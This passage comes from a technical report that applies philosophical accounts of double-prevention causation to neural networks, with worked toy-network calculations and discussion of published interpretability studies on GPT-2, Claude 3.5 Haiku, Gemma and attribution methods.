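| s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
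| **Releaser on from step 1:** c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By step 5, every unit has the same value in both runs. On Skow's account, the releaser caused the output to come on in the first run, where it interrupted the suppressor, but not in the second.

The same weights and final values can give different verdicts, and something similar happens with guns. A single-action revolver fires if someone holds the trigger down, then draws back and releases the hammer with the other hand. Here the held trigger only keeps the sear from catching, and people would probably say that releasing the hammer fired the gun.

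Another difficulty is that Skow allows only events, not states, to be causes or effects. The output coming on at step 5 is an event, but in a single forward pass a unit just has a value, so on a strict reading not even the driver causes the output. To apply the account, one has to treat being active as something a unit does.

Suppose a suppressor in an early layer of a transformer adds −1 to the residual stream in some direction, and a component in a later layer adds 1 and cancels it. The suppressor has already acted, but that isn't enough to make this interrupting, since Judge Tally also blocked a warning that was already on its way. If nothing reads that direction between the two layers, the −1 held nothing back, and the later component was blocking. If a component in between stayed inactive because of the −1, and a similar component became active after the cancellation, the case is much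 closer to the spring. One could reply that even an unread −1 kept the running total down, as the sear keeps the spring compressed, so the unread case may be one of Skow's borderline cases.

### Sensitivity across many inputs

Woodward also describes a version of sensitivity that suits networks, based on how often the counterfactual holds across a chosen, weighted set of background conditions. For a network, the conditions can be a collection of inputs. On each input, a researcher would set the releaser to 1, leave the driver as it is and check whether the output is 1. To test the second counterfactual, the researcher would set the releaser to 0 and check whether the output is 0.

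In the example network, if both inputs are always either 0 or 1, the second counterfactual holds on every input, for the driver as well as for the releaser. The first holds for the releaser only where the driver is on, and for the driver only where the releaser is on. The result therefore depends on how common each of them is:

| Collection of inputs | Driver on | Releaser on | First counterfactual holds for the releaser | First counterfactual holds for the driver |
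|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| B | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |

In collection A the driver is an insensitive cause and the releaser a sensitive one, and in collection B this is reversed. Sensitivity therefore does not identify which unit works by double prevention. This need not be a problem for Woodward, who counts lactose as a straightforward cause, but it means sensitivity cannot explain why only the driver seems to contribute something to the output.

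Woodward gives a reason to expect double preventers to be more sensitive than other causes: they have no effect unless another cause is already at work. The releaser does depend on the driver in this way, but because the suppressor is on by default, the driver depends just as much on the releaser. The driver could usually produce the effect without the releaser only in a network whose suppressor is normally off.

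The choice of inputs and the decision to set the releaser by hand also matter. Setting it by hand can create combinations that never occur otherwise, such as a releaser that is on while its usual driver is off. Woodward gives little weight to far-fetched circumstances, so a researcher might count only inputs on which the releaser comes on without intervention. If training has made the releaser and the driver come on together, the output will nearly always follow the releaser on those inputs, much as the enzymes follow lactose. The releaser would then be an insensitive cause on ordinary text, even if someone could write a prompt that turns it on without the driver.

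## How transformer components release an output

In the example network, the releaser frees the output by silencing the suppressor, and none of the releaser's own activity reaches the output. A transformer component can free an output in at least three ways. It can add the opposite of what a suppressor wrote (cancellation), push a suppressing feature below the level at which it activates (thresholding), or weaken a rival that competes with the output for a fixed total (competition). How much of the releaser's own activity reaches the output depends on which of these it uses.

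### Cancellation

Suppose a driver adds 2 to the residual stream in the direction that favours some token, and a suppressor then adds −2. If a later component adds 2 in the same direction, the total is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, the same as from the driver alone. The suppressor is still active, however, and its −2 remains in the sum.

Cancellation hardly raises the puzzle about the releaser, because the cancelling component adds to the output's total just as the driver does. It counts as a canceller only if it writes its 2 in response to the suppressor's −2, so that without the suppressor it would write nothing and the total would still be 2. If it writes 2 regardless, the total without the suppressor would be 4, and the component is a second driver.

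Trained models contain suppressors that write in this way. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two attention heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, that lower the score of whichever name they attend to. They guess that these heads make the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues often found similar features in late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One activates when "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers its score. Because such suppressors act so late, few layers remain that could cancel their effect.

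### Thresholding

Many of the features that researchers study have a threshold above zero. These features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One common type uses a function called JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise.

A threshold makes the release more abrupt. Suppose the suppressor in the example network used JumpReLU with θ = 0.6. With the driver on and the releaser at 0.19, the suppressor's total is 0.62, which is above θ, so its activation is also 0.62 and the output is 0.38. With the releaser at 0.21, the total is 0.58, so the suppressor drops to 0 and the output jumps to 1.

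However, this threshold is part of the autoencoder. Many transformers, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use smoother functions than ReLU in their own units, so a feature at exactly 0 may correspond to activations that have only declined a little. Hall's and Gallow's analyses both depend on whether a silent suppressor counts as an absence, but in these models the suppressor may be exactly silent only in the researchers' description.

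Lindsey and colleagues report an apparent release of this type when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" with "large". Features that respond to an English opening quotation mark inhibit a feature that lowers the score of the English word "large" and raises the scores of its equivalents in languages such as French. The same component can therefore be a suppressor for one output and a driver for another.

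Researchers can also release an output by suppressing the features that inhibit it. When someone asks Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas, features for refusing and for the chat setting inhibit features for warning the user. After Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the chat-setting features, Haiku immediately gave a warning in capital letters instead of its standard refusal.

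### Competition through softmax

The final softmax computes a token's probability as e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every token. Suppose there are only two tokens, a target with a logit of 2 and a rival with a logit of 3. Since e² is about 7.4 and e³ about 20.1, the target's probability is 7.4 / 27.5, or 27%. If some component lowers the rival's logit to 0 and leaves the target's at 2, the rival's term becomes 1 and the target's probability rises to 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%.

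The rival token acts as the suppressor here, but its probability never reaches zero. Even at a logit of −5 it keeps a small share, and the target has 99.9%. The target's gain also depends on the other tokens. With a third token at a logit of 2, the same change in the rival's logit raises the target's probability only from 21% to 47%.

Whether the component that lowered the rival's logit is a cause depends on what counts as the effect. If the effect is the target's logit being 2, the component makes no difference, so even a counterfactual theory excludes it. If the effect is the target's probability, it depends on the component. If the effect is which token appears, and the program always picks the most probable one, lowering the rival's logit changes the output only if it falls below 2. Researchers often measure the difference between the two logits instead of choosing one of them, and in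 the two-token example this difference goes from −1 to 2.

Such competition may occur when Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". Features for 4 + 5 push towards the incorrect output "9". Another feature, which marks 9 as an intermediate step, mainly lowers the score of "9". That would leave more probability for "27" without raising its score. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the effect is weak and may not matter in the model itself.

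### Competition inside attention

An attention head scores its own position in the text and each earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight, so lowering one position's score increases what the head copies from the others.

Wang and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 small. They used sentences that introduce Mary and John together and then break off at "John gave a drink to", so that the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its Name Mover Heads look back over the names and copy the one they attend to into the output. Four earlier heads, the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John), write a signal that lowers the Name Mover Heads' attention to both occurrences of "John", so most of the attention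 goes to "Mary".

Replacing the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads with the signal from sentences containing three unrelated names made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal carries information about which name and, more importantly, which position to avoid. It contains nothing about Mary, although the output "Mary" depends on it.

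The S-Inhibition Heads resemble the releaser, and the attention to "John" resembles the suppressor. Unlike the probabilities from the final softmax, the attention weights set how much information the Name Mover Heads pass on. If the scores for "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" are all 2, "Mary" gets 33% of the attention. If the scores for "John" fall to 0, "Mary" gets 79%, and the heads copy more than twice as much from that position. The release makes the driver deliver more, whereas in the example network the driver delivers 1 either way. The S-Inhibition Heads also write directly to the heads that relay the name, while the releaser in the example network has no connection to the relay.

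Release of this kind can also suppress the correct output. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave a rate of 0.4%. With both names repeated, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This may explain the errors, though the researchers say they do not fully understand why they occur.

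### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the fullest documented case of release in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is fictitious, so the model can rely only on the pattern of such sentences. When someone asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologizes for not finding any record of him. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

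The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later ones on a single prompt. For Batkin, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that activate on almost any chat prompt excite this group directly, so it is on by default. The group is also excited by "unknown name" features, which receive input from the words of the name and a general feature for first names. Features related to sport promote naming a sport, but the model still apologizes.

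In the prompt about Michael Jordan, features specific to him excite features that promote "Basketball". They also excite "known answer" and "known entity" features, which activate on questions about people and topics the model probably knows about. Both the Jordan features and the "known answer" group inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are then inactive or less active than in the prompt about Batkin.

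The researchers checked this account in the model by setting one group of features at a time to a multiple of its ordinary activation, sometimes a negative multiple. The percentages below give each group's activation as a share of its highest activation in the unaltered runs.

| Question about | Group changed | "Known answer" | "Unknown name" | "Can't answer" | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
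| Batkin | none | 28% | 100% | 100% | apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "known answer" | +5× | 13% | 32% | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "can't answer" | 31% | 100% | −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name" | 27% | −20× | 7% | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | none | 100% | 4% | 10% | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "known answer" | −20× | 30% | 300% | words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | 90% | 10% | +20× | apology (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
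| Jordan | "unknown name" | 106% | +20× | 8% | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of these results fit the account. Strengthening the "known answer" group weakened the default, and the model named a sport for someone who does not exist. Reversing that group in the Jordan run raised "can't answer" to three times its level for Batkin, and the correct answer disappeared. The last row does not fit. In the graph, "unknown name" is one of the things that excite "can't answer", yet raising it to 20 times its ordinary strength left "can't answer" at 8% and the answer intact.

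### A familiar name without an answer

The same circuit may explain how some hallucinations, or invented answers, arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. But it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers and a less familiar name.

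In the Batson run, none of the "known answer" features were active. When they were activated at +5×, the reply described Batson as a researcher but gave no title. At +15×, it included an invented work about ethics in business, "The Batson Principle". In the Karpathy run, several "known answer" features were already weakly active. Pushing these down to −5× and then −10× raised "can't answer" to 32% and then 57%, and eventually the reply became an apology. The apology still mentioned Karpathy's many influential papers on deep learning, so the model could still retrieve information about him but no longer attempted an answer.

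Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the "known answer" features respond to the familiarity of the name and can activate even when the model has no answer to the particular question. The features then inhibit the default refusal, and the model produces a plausible guess. This explanation is convincing for the Karpathy prompt, where the reverse experiment restored the refusal, but the researchers claim only that it accounts for some hallucinations.

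The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published cases because something interesting turned up. The graphs describe a substitute model that replaces the original units with 30 million features and keeps the attention patterns fixed. The researchers labeled the "unknown name" features based on their place in the circuit, although these features activate on last names generally. They also had to intervene at strengths far above the features' ordinary activations, so they infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

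### Familiarity in Gemma and Llama

Some months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features activated almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown entities activated on "Michael Joordan" but not on the correct spelling.

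Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

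The "unknown" feature also appears to act on the relay, the attention heads that copy facts from the position of the entity's name to the end of the prompt when the model answers a factual question. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even when the name was familiar. So the feature may both promote a refusal and keep the facts from reaching the end of the prompt. The second effect is like the altered example network, in which the suppressor inhibits the relay.

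Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the two main features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The strong intervention still worked, raising the rate at which the model declined questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Raising the "unknown" feature only to a value near the top of its range on ordinary inputs changed the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Raising the feature to a value beyond that range increased the rate by 12 points.

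They also tested the release directly by copying a value from a question about a known entity into a matched question about an unknown one. They did this for the published features and for a familiarity direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on known and unknown entities. The table shows how much of the difference in declining between the two kinds of question this removed.

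| What Che and Li copied into the unknown-entity question | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 20% |
| Gemma, familiarity direction | 61% |
| Llama, familiarity direction | 7% |

The effects of the two single features were too small to distinguish from zero with 148 question pairs. The familiarity direction had a much larger effect in Gemma, so something at that position helps to release an answer there at ordinary values, even if the published features account for little of the effect. In Llama, the same direction hardly released anything. Copying the other way, from an unknown entity to a known one, reproduced 89% of the difference in Llama, so an unfamiliar value could cause a refusal there even though a familiar value could not lift one.

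Che and Li did not test Claude, and they copied single features or one direction, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups. Their result is still a reason not to take the Haiku experiments at face value, because those experiments also used activations far outside the ordinary range.

### Defaults in other models

Recognising a name releases an answer only if the model would otherwise refuse. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports on small Polish language models whose activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Their 2,520 audited answers about athletes, 42 of whom do not exist, included only two refusals and one hedged answer. These models resemble the example network with the suppressor's bias set to 0, where the output is the same whether the releaser is on or off.

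*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) likewise separates a model's familiarity with a name from its policy for acting on that familiarity. Of twelve models tested, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. Adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer changed its refusal rate from 24% to 100% on well-known entities and from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. This result too shows the effect of an intervention, but leaves open how much the model relies on that direction without one.

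A different task gives stronger evidence of a default that other features switch off. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model usually answers no. "Gate" features in later layers promote that answer and are most active when there is no injection. Injections activate "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, and these features inhibit the gates.

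Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the main gate. When the researchers reset the top gates to their no-injection levels, the rate at which the model reported an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. In this task, the model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because something has suppressed the "No" response. No single component releases the output, since there are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers and each contributes little.

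The gate's pattern is much weaker in the version of Gemma without chat training. Haiku's default also depends on the chat setting, since Haiku completed the bare sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". So in both models, the suppressor's strength seems to come largely from post-training.

### Where Haiku matches the example network

The main parts correspond closely. The Jordan features are the driver, the features that promote "Basketball" are the relay, and the "can't answer" group is the suppressor. The chat features keep the suppressor on by default, as the bias does. The "known answer" group is the releaser, and its connections to the suppressor are inhibitory. Here too, some features determine the answer and others allow it. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin got the model to name a sport but did not determine which one.

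The clearest difference from the example network is that the default is not fully silent. On the Jordan prompt, "can't answer" remains at 10% and "unknown name" at 4%, whereas the example suppressor is at exactly 0. On Hall's analysis, a partly active suppressor in the example network counts as an event, which makes the releaser a producer of the output's exact value. By the same reasoning, the "known answer" features would help to produce the exact probability of "Basketball", but not the fact that "Basketball" was the answer. It seems odd for their status as producers to depend on whether the last 10% is there.

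In the example network, the suppressor only blocks, so the output is 0 when the releaser is off. In Haiku, the suppressing "can't answer" features also promote a different output, the apology, which competes with "Basketball" in the final softmax. The release therefore combines inhibition and competition. Inhibiting the "can't answer" features weakens the apology, which leaves more probability for "Basketball" even if its score does not change.

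The driver also does part of the releasing, because the Jordan features both excite the "known answer" group and directly inhibit "can't answer". On most questions about famous people, the driver and the releaser activate together. The Karpathy prompt separates them, because the name is familiar enough to weaken the refusal but the model has no correct paper title to supply.

The counterfactual test requires switching the releaser off, but the researchers set the "known answer" features to −20×, a negative activation that no ordinary input produces. The Jordan run therefore shows what happens when something pushes hard in the opposite direction. The Batkin run comes closest to an ordinary absence, with the "known answer" group at 28%, but the driver was missing there too. "Basketball" probably depends on the familiar-name features at their ordinary values, but these experiments do not establish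 this.

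## What attribution, ablation and circuit tests say about the releasing part

The Haiku experiments pushed groups of features to many times their ordinary strength. Researchers also have more routine ways to find which parts of a network matter for an output, and the example network is small enough that they can be applied by hand. The calculations below are original to this report. They let k, the strength of the releaser's inhibition, vary instead of keeping it at 2. The driver and the releaser are both at 1 except where a test changes them.

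### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a value inside the network, and activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this on a sound classifier. They copied the output of one early block from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording into a run on a rain recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, which changed the model's answer.

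Mueller and colleagues define a component's effect as the output measure when the component has its natural value minus the same measure when it has some other value. They take the idea from David Lewis's account of causal dependence, so these tests measure dependence by design.

With the releaser on, the output is min(k, 1), the smaller of k and 1. With the releaser at 0, the suppressor is at 1 and the output is 0, so ablating the releaser lowers the output by min(k, 1). Ablating the driver also brings the output to 0, so the two ablations have the same effect for every value of k.

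Patching runs the test in the other direction. If the driver is on and the releaser is off, the output is 0, and copying in the releaser's value of 1 brings the output back to min(k, 1). But if both are off, patching in the releaser alone does nothing because the relay is still at 0, and patching in the driver alone does nothing because the suppressor is still at 1. So when two inputs differ in both the driver and the releaser, each part looks indispensable when ablated alone but useless when patched in alone. The same thing happens with any output that needs two parts at once, so it isn't specific to double prevention. Because of it, a patching report has to include what else differed between the two runs.

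### Gradients

An ablation needs a fresh run of the model for every component, which is expensive when there are millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one nudged each activation slightly. The estimated effect of replacing an activation is then

gradient × (new activation − old activation).

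When the new activation is zero, the estimated change in output is minus the gradient times the activation, so gradient times activation estimates how much the output would drop under zero ablation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat the result of activation patching as the true effect and ask when the estimate is wrong.

Gradient attribution is unreliable for the releaser. If k is below 1, the suppressor is still partly active, and a small change in the releaser changes the output at a rate of k. If k is above 1, the suppressor's total input is below zero, so a small change in the releaser doesn't affect the output.

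| k | Suppressor | Output | Drop when the releaser is set to 0 | Releaser's gradient × activation | Driver's gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attribution assigned to the releaser grows as it silences more of the suppressor, then falls to zero once the suppressor is completely silent, even though the output depends on the releaser most at that point.

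Gradients agree with Hall's analysis in all three rows, but for different reasons, so the agreement does not show that gradients measure production. On both, the releaser counts as a producer while the suppressor is partly active and stops being one at k = 2. (Relevance propagation jumps in the same way, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, cite proofs that its basic rule equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor.) Hall leaves out the releaser because a silent suppressor is an omission, whereas the gradient is 0 because a small change to the releaser makes no difference. A driver can have a gradient of 0 for that second reason too. If the output unit could not go above 1 and the driver was at 3, a small change to the driver would not affect the output, so the driver's gradient times activation would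 be 0 even though it produced the whole output. The agreement in the table therefore depends on the driver not being saturated.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at 2, so the gradient there gives x zero credit. With the driver on, the example network computes this function, with x = k·c. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the zero credit as a plain error. One of their axioms requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets some credit. Accepting this axiom means accepting that dependence is enough for credit, so the axiom rules out any method that, on principle, gives the releaser none.

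Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found that standard tools work poorly for studying inhibition in image models because ReLU treats positive and negative total inputs differently. They suggest studying images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the parts of the network downstream of the patched component. The example network fits this well, since the releaser's own activation is unremarkable and the flat stretch is in the suppressor. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly the gradient changes, but it would not help here. At k = 2 the output is flat around the releaser's actual value, so the gradient and curvature are both 0. The correction also assumes smooth functions, which most transformers use, but ReLU is not smooth. Using a smooth function would probably not be enough,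 though, because smooth functions also flatten out far below their bend.

Their multi-step version is more accurate because it splits the replacement into smaller steps and takes a new gradient at the start of each. With five steps from c = 1 down to c = 0, the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the estimated change is −0.8, compared with a true change of −1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

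### Integrating the gradient

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the actual input. As the releaser goes from 0 to 1 with k = 2 and the driver on, the gradient is 2 until the suppressor goes silent at c = 0.5, and 0 after that. The integral is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full effect of ablation. For any k, it is min(k, 1).

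Edge attribution patching scores each connection between components by a gradient estimate like the one above. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined it with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over blends of the clean input and a corrupted one. Both *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) cite flat gradients at the clean input as the reason to prefer EAP-IG. The problem is worse when the effect is measured by KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. At the clean input nothing has changed yet, so the divergence and its gradient are both 0, and without the averaging every connection would score 0.

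The averaged result depends on the baseline, however. In the calculation above, only the releaser differed between the baseline and the actual input. If the driver and the releaser are both 0 in the baseline, the output stays at 0 for the first third of the path to the actual input, because the suppressor is still stronger than the relay. From there to the halfway point, the output depends on both inputs. After that the suppressor is silent, so only the driver has a nonzero gradient. The releaser's total is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and the driver's is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3.

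Other methods divide the credit differently. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. It passes back the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input, instead of a gradient. An input's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it adds to the output when the inputs are switched on one at a time in every possible order.

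| Method, at k = 2 | Credit to the releaser | Credit to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Setting one part at a time to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with only the releaser off | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with both off | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| DeepLIFT (its basic rule), reference with both off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, starting with both off | 1/2 | 1/2 |

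In the third row, the driver gets no credit because it has the same value in the baseline. This makes sense if the goal is to explain why the output differs between two runs, but it would be strange as an account of what the output is made of.

In the fourth row, raising k from 2 to 9 makes the releaser stronger but reduces its share from 1/3 to 1/10, because it silences the suppressor earlier on the path and so makes a difference over less of it. Ablating the releaser still lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues notice a similar disagreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values for the minimum of two numbers, and say that preferring one of the two answers seems somewhat subjective.

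None of these divisions corresponds to Hall's distinction. Integrated gradients can't draw it because another of their axioms requires that two networks that always compute the same output get the same attributions, even if they are built differently inside. At k = 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the example network computes ReLU(a + c − 1), and so does a single unit with a bias of −1 that both inputs excite directly. Integrated gradients give each input 1/2 in both cases, although c is a releaser in the example network and a second driver in the single unit. The axiom is sensible for someone who cares only about how the output responds to the inputs, but whether a part produces or releases depends on how the network is built.

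### Attribution graphs

The graphs behind the Haiku findings work differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. Their substitute model relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's blocks of units using features that are rarely active. Besides the attention patterns, they hold the normalisation at its actual values for the prompt, and they add an error term wherever the imitation is imperfect. The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the scores of possible next tokens. Each edge has the weight

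source feature's activation × connection weight,

where the connection weight combines all the direct routes from the source to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total before its activation function (a JumpReLU) applies.

If each unit of the example network is a feature, the graph for k = 0.5 has edges of −0.5 from the releaser to the suppressor and from the suppressor to the output. Someone reading the graph can see that the releaser inhibits a unit that inhibits the output. When k = 2, the suppressor is inactive, so the graph has no node for it and the releaser has nothing to connect to. The graph then contains only the driver, the relay and the output.

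The edge formula does not hide the releaser, because it uses the target's total before the threshold and so doesn't go flat as the gradient of the output does. If a researcher adds the suppressor to the graph by hand, the edge from the releaser to it is −2. But the edge from the suppressor to the output is 0 × −1 = 0, because the suppressor is silent. In the run with the releaser off, the edge from the suppressor to the output is −1, and the edge from the releaser to the suppressor is 0 × −2 = 0. Each run's graph is therefore missing half of the path, and finding the whole path requires combining the two graphs. In this respect the method fits well with accounts on which release involves a comparison between two runs and production involves a single run.

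Ameisen and colleagues discuss the difficulty openly. They say that the method relies on the assumption that only active features matter, and that this "need not be the case", giving the "can't answer" features as their example. Of the 30 million features for Haiku, an average of only 235 were active on each token. The question is how to find the few that matter among the millions that are silent. They suggest three approaches:

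- A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, though this gives up the advantage of exploring without a hypothesis.
- Comparing two similar prompts shows which features are active on one of them only. This is how they found the "can't answer" circuit, with Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin.
- One could ablate active features one at a time and list the silent features that become active, which they describe as "one ablation away" from being active. They offer this as a possibility and had not carried it out.

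All three involve what would have happened otherwise. The third would work in the example network, because switching off the releaser turns on the suppressor, but it would fail if a second releaser kept the suppressor silent. Ameisen and colleagues also considered avoiding the problem by studying the connection weights directly, without any particular prompt. These weights include many meaningless connections, and a natural way to filter them is to keep only pairs of features that are active together. That filter would remove the pairs in which one feature reliably silences the other.

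The graphs also miss release through attention, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, for example, work by changing where later heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts. A component that cancels a suppressor's contribution is easier to find, because it adds to the total and gets an ordinary positive edge.

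To shorten the graphs, they score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, either ignoring the signs of the edges or setting negative edges to 0. At k = 0.5, ignoring the signs gives the relay two thirds of the direct influence on the output and the suppressor one third, even though the suppressor is lowering the output. Setting negative edges to 0 removes the suppressor, and the releaser along with it. Influence scores predicted fairly well how ablating one feature affects another (rank correlation 0.72). But the graphs contain only active features, so that comparison could not have included a suppressor whose activation was 0.

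Later work has repaired other parts of the method. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mentions two extensions, one that accounts for attention and one that uses a different kind of replacement layer. The first could help with release through attention, but neither addresses inactive features. For gradient methods, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass through attention so that it approximates ablating several parts together, which matters when one part makes up for the loss of another. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, according to its PyPI page, still computes effects only for "non-zero" features, though it lets users set any feature to any value. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses only active features as nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points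 out that the substitute model behaves like the original only on the prompt it was built for, and keeps the 7,500 most influential features. An inactive suppressor has no influence by that measure, so it would be left out.

### Keeping only the circuit

The last kind of test checks whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce the output. The researcher keeps the circuit's components, replaces the values of all the others, and sees whether the output is preserved. With k = 2, a natural proposal for the example network is the driver, the relay and the output. Setting the rest to 0 gives an output of ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, the same as in the whole network, so the releaser looks dispensable.

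That result depends on the value that replaces the suppressor's activation. If the releaser is on for half of a set of inputs, the suppressor's average activation is 0.5, and replacing its activation with that average gives an output of 0.5.

| Kept, besides the output | What happens to the rest | Suppressor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, relay | All set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driver, relay | Suppressor set to its average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
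| Driver, relay | Suppressor copied from a run with the releaser off | 1 | 0 |
| Driver, relay, suppressor | Releaser set to 0, suppressor recomputed | 1 | 0 |
| Driver, relay, suppressor, releaser | Nothing left to replace | 0 | 1 |

The fourth row is the ordinary ablation of the releaser. Comparing it with the first row shows that adding a component can make a circuit fail. When ablated activations are set to zero, a circuit needs the releaser only if it includes the suppressor, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit will drop both.

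When the releaser is at its average of 0.5, it is still just strong enough to silence the suppressor. The suppressor's value is then 0, even though its own average is 0.5.

The first row resembles Hall's test for whether a set of events is sufficient, which assumes that nothing else occurs at that time. But Hall's assumption covers only one moment, and the laws determine everything afterwards, which is why the releaser belongs to the minimally sufficient set at the input layer. Zeroing the releaser and the suppressor together applies the assumption to both moments. The network could not produce this run on its own, because with the releaser off the suppressor would be at 1. Hall's analysis distinguishes the driver from the releaser by comparing the two layers, which the circuit test does not do.

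Testing the circuit on more inputs helps only if, in some of them, the driver is on and the releaser is off. The circuit of driver, relay and output matches the whole network on the other three on/off combinations, and a dataset may not include the one where it fails. For example, if a test of Haiku used only questions about famous people, a circuit without the familiar-name features could match the model perfectly.

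Several different circuits can each score perfectly on every input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with all other parts removed and found 85 that were always right. They suggest that excluding a component should need a causal justification. In the example network, a researcher who leaves out the suppressor might then have to explain that it was silent because of the releaser.

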